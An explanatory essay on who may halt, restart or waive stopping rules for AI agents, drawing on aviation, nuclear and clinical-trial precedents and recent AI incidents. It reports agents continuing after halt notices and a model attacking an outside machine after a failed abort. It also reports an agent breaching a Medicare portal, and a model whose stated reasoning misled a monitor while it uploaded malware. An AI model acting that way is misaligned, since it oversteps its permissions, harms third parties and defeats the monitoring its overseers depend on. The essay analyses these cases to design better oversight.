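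The study covered only one company and didn't measure whether the stops prevented injuries, but it suggests that halting work is easier to order when there is another way to get it done. An engineer may halt the migration more readily if a second attempt is already scheduled for the following night.

Fighter aircraft provide the clearest evidence of results. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control and pulls it up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to Popular Science, two of the pilots had passed out in flight and would almost certainly have died. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. That would be about 74% of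 all F-16 deaths, but the estimate comes from an organization with an interest in the system's success.

The system is designed to act only when needed to prevent a collision, as Air Combat Command explains, which limits the nuisance to pilots. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override it. The person pursuing the goal can therefore waive the rule, but a pilot who does so wrongly is likely to die, whereas a manager who wrongly approves a deletion loses other people's records.

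### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively. These people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
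- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last requirement rules out a button that merely kills the program during draining. The law allows the supplier to build the measures into the system or specify measures for the customer to put in place. Either way, they must suit the risks and how autonomously the system operates.

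Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. The requirement applies to acting on a match, and one person may be enough to stop the system. But Article 14 doesn't specify who may restart a halted system or waive a stopping rule, so a company could comply and still let a manager facing a deadline do both.

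These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Garrigues reports that the new date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that moves a company's customer records would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

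### Many to halt, few to restart

A company could let many people halt the agent but only a few restart it, and forbid anyone rewarded for finishing the task from waiving a rule on their own. This design favors halting because an unnecessary halt is usually easier to recover from than a mistaken waiver.

Some clinical trials already let several bodies order a stop. In the trial described in *Evaluating early administration of the hydroxymethylglutaryl-CoA reductase inhibitor simvastatin*, the ethics committee or the medicines regulator could require an early end, and the steering committee or the sponsor could decide on one after hearing from the monitors.

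But each additional person who can halt the job adds false stops. Suppose records are missing on one night in 100, and each watcher independently notices on half of those nights but wrongly halts the job on 1% of the others. The table uses the earlier values, in which a correct stop saves 1,095 before the deletion and 800 during draining, and a false stop loses 5 before the deletion and 300 during draining.

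| Watchers who can halt | Bad nights caught | Good nights halted | Net gain over 100 nights, before the deletion | Net gain over 100 nights, during draining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% | 543 | 103 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 3.0% | 943 | −182 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 1,047 | −2,041 |

The company should let all ten watchers halt the job before the deletion, but during draining it does better if only one can. The others could still ask for a more accurate check, which delays the work less than reopening the old database. "Anyone may stop the agent" is therefore a good rule only for the parts of a task where stopping does little harm.

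The table's figures also depend on each watcher staying alert however many others there are. Psychologists have found that people are slower to act when others are present, partly because each feels less responsible, and ISHN, a safety magazine, applies this to stop-work authority. If sharing the job reduced each watcher's chance of noticing from 50% to 5%, ten of them together would catch 40% of the bad nights, while one attentive person would catch 50%. The company should make one named person responsible for watching and let the others halt the agent too.

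Restricting who can restart the job prevents someone from undoing a halt before anyone has investigated it. It can also cause delays, since the one engineer who can restart the job may be asleep. The company can avoid some of these delays by deciding beforehand which restarts need no approval. For example, the agent already retries after a dropped connection, which requires no human judgment.

The strongest argument is for restricting waivers, because the manager who wants to finish is most likely to mistake a real trigger for a false alarm. Suppose the manager would approve 40% of the waivers that should be refused, and a records officer would approve 10%. If both must agree and they judge independently, only 4% get through. If the officer defers to the manager, 40% still do. Requiring both also blocks more good requests. If each independently refuses 10% of them, together they refuse 19%.

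An independent person has a bias too. A records officer who is held responsible for lost data but never for delays has an incentive to refuse waivers, and a company that refuses every waiver has to follow its rule even when the rule is wrong. The company could reduce this bias by reviewing the officer's refusals as well as the approvals.

The design works worst in an emergency, such as a failing disk during draining, when there may be no time to find a second person to approve a waiver. The company could keep a deputy on call who has no stake in the deadline. If the deputy can't be reached, the company could let the engineer waive the rule for the current operation only, with an automatic report to the records officer. The deletion would still need a separate decision the next day.

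## How does override authority fail?

Override authority can fail even when a company gives it to the right people. They have to keep paying attention, learn of problems in time, want to stop the agent and say so. The stop command also has to work.

### The person in charge wants to finish

On Everest in 1996, both expedition leaders climbed past limits they had set themselves. Users of coding agents override safeguards in a milder way when they switch off approval requests that slow them down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions in its coding agent started in a mode that skips these requests. About 62% of users had used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

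The figures suggest that if the person doing the work can turn a check off, it will often be off. They don't show that the users were reckless, because many of those sessions could probably do little harm. In the database example, the company can remove delete permission from both the agent's account and the manager's, so that switching off the requests would not make the deletion possible.

### Subordinates stay silent

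On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while they dealt with a landing-gear fault and prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. The flight engineer warned that another 15 minutes would leave them very low on fuel. The aircraft ran out and crashed, killing 10 of the 189 people aboard. In its 1979 accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain had failed to monitor the fuel properly or to respond to the crew's remarks about it. The Board also found that the other two crew members had contributed to the accident because they either did not grasp how serious the shortage was or did not get their concern across.

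A study the Board published in 1994 found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge an error in 31 of 37 airline accidents. Much of the research on plan continuation errors is based on those 37 accidents. Nobody knows how often crews stay silent on flights that land safely.

Airlines responded with crew resource management, training that teaches junior crew to state concerns plainly and captains to invite them. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 accounts of such training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behavior as intended, but it was unclear whether it had made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that this would be hard to establish either way.

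A company can also require explicit approval instead of treating silence as consent. If the migration goes ahead unless someone objects, a junior analyst who doubts the order count has to confront the manager to stop it. If the analyst and the engineer must each say "go" before draining can begin, the analyst can prevent it by staying silent. This works only if people don't say "go" out of habit.

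### The reviewer stops looking

Override authority can fail when people approve requests out of habit. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that users are inattentive, because most requests are harmless.

In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a second model that checks actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

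The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Part of the decline may also have arisen because careless testers got through more requests and so made up more of those who were left. Even so, the decline suggests a risk for the migration. If an engineer had to approve all 40 steps, the deletion would be the last request of the night, when the engineer is likely to be least attentive.

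Adding a tired reviewer to the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%.

A good automatic check may also make people look less carefully. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it raises no alarm, without checking other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students with a computer aid that was usually right responded correctly to 59% of the few events it missed, while students without the aid responded correctly to 97%. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that the bias affects experts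 too and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

Automated reviewers don't get tired, but an agent's reasoning can still mislead them. During a cybersecurity exercise in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later gave the record to one of its monitoring models, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, compared with about 50% after researchers removed the agent's reasoning. Partly for this reason, Claude Code's classifier never receives the agent's explanations.

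People may review requests better when they get fewer, more substantial ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests, although they may reject plans because they want different software rather than because they see a danger. For the migration, the company could drop the routine requests and ask for approval only before the deletion. The form could require the engineer to type the number of records in each database, which is hard to do without looking.

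The company should also check what happens when nobody is there to answer. Claude Code prompts the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, but if it is running unattended, it ends the process. Ending the process during draining would leave the old database closed until something else reopened it.

### The agent carries on after a halt

Sometimes an agent keeps going after a person tells it to stop, as one did while deleting a researcher's emails. Munirathinam tested this in June with a routine server check (*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, 2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, ran commands to measure a server's disk space, memory and load. After the first or second command, they received a notice that the operation had been halted and that they should run nothing more. The notice came either at the end of a command's output or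 as a message in the conversation.

None of the 40 agents stopped, whichever command the notice followed. On average, they ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the job. The channel affected only whether they acknowledged the notice. All 20 agents that received it as a message acknowledged it and finished anyway, while none of the 20 that received it in a command's output mentioned it.

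Munirathinam then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same check, with the notice in the second command's output. The model stopped in 16 of 20 runs. The table compares these results with a separate test in which a server's login notice prohibited AI agents from entering.

| Model | Refused to start | Stopped partway through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
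| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Munirathinam concludes that requests work less well once an agent has started a task. That fits the two OpenAI models but not Gemini, which stopped partway more often than it refused to start. The notices and tasks also differed between the two tests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having already started.

Ignoring a notice in a command's output may not be a mistake, because attackers plant instructions in the text that agents read, and a well-designed agent should distrust such instructions. The server check was also harmless to finish. The agents that acknowledged a message in the conversation and carried on are harder to excuse.

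Most of these models are old, but a newer one did little better. In another test of six models on a simulated task, Gemini stopped every time, while each of the others, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most 5 of 20 runs. Munirathinam then had the harness search each tool result for the halt notice and end the loop itself. As expected when the harness enforces the stop, all 120 runs with the notice stopped. The harness ended none of the 60 runs without the notice.

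Under this design, anyone who can write the halt notice into a file that the agent reads could stop the migration in the middle of draining. The company should instead send halts to the harness through a separate channel that requires a login.

### The stop command fails

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a test but couldn't. Anthropic was testing its hacking ability by having it break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The model accidentally gave the target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It recognized this and issued a command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times.

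The model then looked for another way. The exercise was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a second configuration error had left a connection open. The model found a machine belonging to an outside party, took a password from a file and gained full control of it. It collected more passwords, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model had used up its token budget.

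Anthropic says it is less concerned about this incident than about three similar ones, largely because the model tried to abort. That attempt failed, but the failure doesn't excuse what the model did next, since it could have kept doing nothing. Its recorded reasoning includes no question about whether it had permission to attack the outside machine.

Bouke's model of repeated attempts shows how much a working stop command matters. In the earlier example of an impossible task, the agent had a 1% chance of going out of bounds and a 2% chance of stopping safely on each attempt. If the stop command is broken, the chance of stopping safely falls to zero.

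| Attempts allowed | Risk if the stop command works | Risk if it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| 40 | 23.5% | 33.1% |
| No limit | 33.3% | 100% |

A short budget therefore protects well against a broken command. Anthropic's exercises ran for about 10 to 34 hours, much closer to the bottom row.

The company can test the abort command before each migration by giving the agent a small task that it can't do and checking that an abort ends the run. The harness should also treat a failed abort as a separate trigger. After the first failure, it could cut the agent's access and call the engineer, making the other seven attempts unnecessary.

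### The news arrives too late

Override authority cannot stop a run that has already ended. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health system. According to Bouke, the breach occurred on 18 June, OpenAI detected it on 11 August, and it was disclosed on 24 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents released in parliament and gives the first two dates as a day later, probably because it uses Canberra time.

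| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the agency keeps for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
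| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | The Australian public learns of the breach | 97 |

The harm seems to have been small. Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, said the agent had reached aggregated medical statistics but no individual's data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He called the impact "relatively minor" and the delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable. OpenAI apologized for the access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

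The delays had different causes and call for different remedies. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach because it was reviewing billions of old runs rather than monitoring this one as it happened. It then took 29 days to tell the agency, and a faster search would not have shortened that delay. The flaw was still there when the agency checked in September, so other intruders could have used it all summer.

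Other cases show that slow detection isn't unusual. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed the intrusion into Hugging Face only well after others had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI. Anthropic didn't find the January incident with the failed abort until August, because its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it. An agent can also delay detection by interfering with the monitoring.

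ASD (2026), Australia's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, advised organizations in July 2026 to consider live monitoring of agents, alerts for unauthorized behavior and a way to halt the agents. OpenAI had not yet found the portal breach. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt its training and evaluation runs when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The halt has to be automatic to stop an intrusion that takes an hour in the early morning.

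A live alert also has to reach someone. The agency checked its inbox once a day, which may be reasonable for tips from the public but would be useless during draining. The company's alert should ring the engineer's phone, then the deputy's if the engineer doesn't answer within five minutes. If neither answers, the harness should reopen the old database.

### The author rewrites the rule

An organization that writes its own stopping rule can usually change it. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards hadn't kept up with their abilities. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

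This argument has some force, because stopping is worth less if a rival will take the dangerous step anyway, just as aborting a drone's mission is worth less if the drone will probably crash on the way home. A rule that ignored this could require a pause that didn't protect anyone.

But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause does the most good when the developer has the most to lose by pausing. Outsiders can't rely on the promise if the developer can withdraw it once rivals get close. In November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the decision in calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." Because Anthropic kept the power to revise its original commitment, it was never fully precommitted to pausing.

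Whoever writes a rule can also weaken it by deciding whether its trigger has been met. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it could no longer use its tests to rule out that the model had reached the next danger threshold for doing AI research on its own. Anthropic went ahead partly on the basis of a survey of its employees, who knew the model well but worked for the company that wanted to release it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the release but objected that the system for making such decisions had broken down, while adding that other developers' systems were worse.

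Rules sometimes need revising, so a company can allow changes, but only between tasks, after a notice period and with the consent of someone who gains nothing from them. The manager could then propose a later deadline for next month's migration, but could not extend the current one at 6:20 a.m. with ten minutes left. A law or agreement that also bound competing AI developers would remove most of Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment.

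### People switch off a safeguard that was right

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. A gauge seemed to show too much water in the system, so within minutes the operators shut down one pump and cut back the other. Part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

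The operators acted on their training, which had stressed the danger of overfilling the system, and on a control panel light that seemed to show that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The deletion command's success message could mislead an engineer in the same way. US regulators later required plants to install instruments that show the valve's actual position.

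People can also remove a safeguard because its drawbacks are easier to see than its benefits. Anthropic built training exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Claude Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and one without. Weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on safety tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

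Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with such exercises scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the original decision exactly, because the later set of exercises was broader than the one removed and the released model had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions.

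People can learn to override even an accurate safeguard if most of its blocks are false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the Claude Code classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of 52 dangerous ones. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block about 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones out of every 100,000. An engineer who waived every block would be right about five times in six, but would also let through all 83 dangerous actions.

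The engineer's record would look good until one of those 83 did serious harm. The company should therefore judge each waiver by the evidence for it, not by how often earlier alarms were false. If the manager says the 412 missing orders are only test orders, the harness could exclude the orders on the manager's list and repeat the comparison. It should keep blocking the deletion if any order is still missing.
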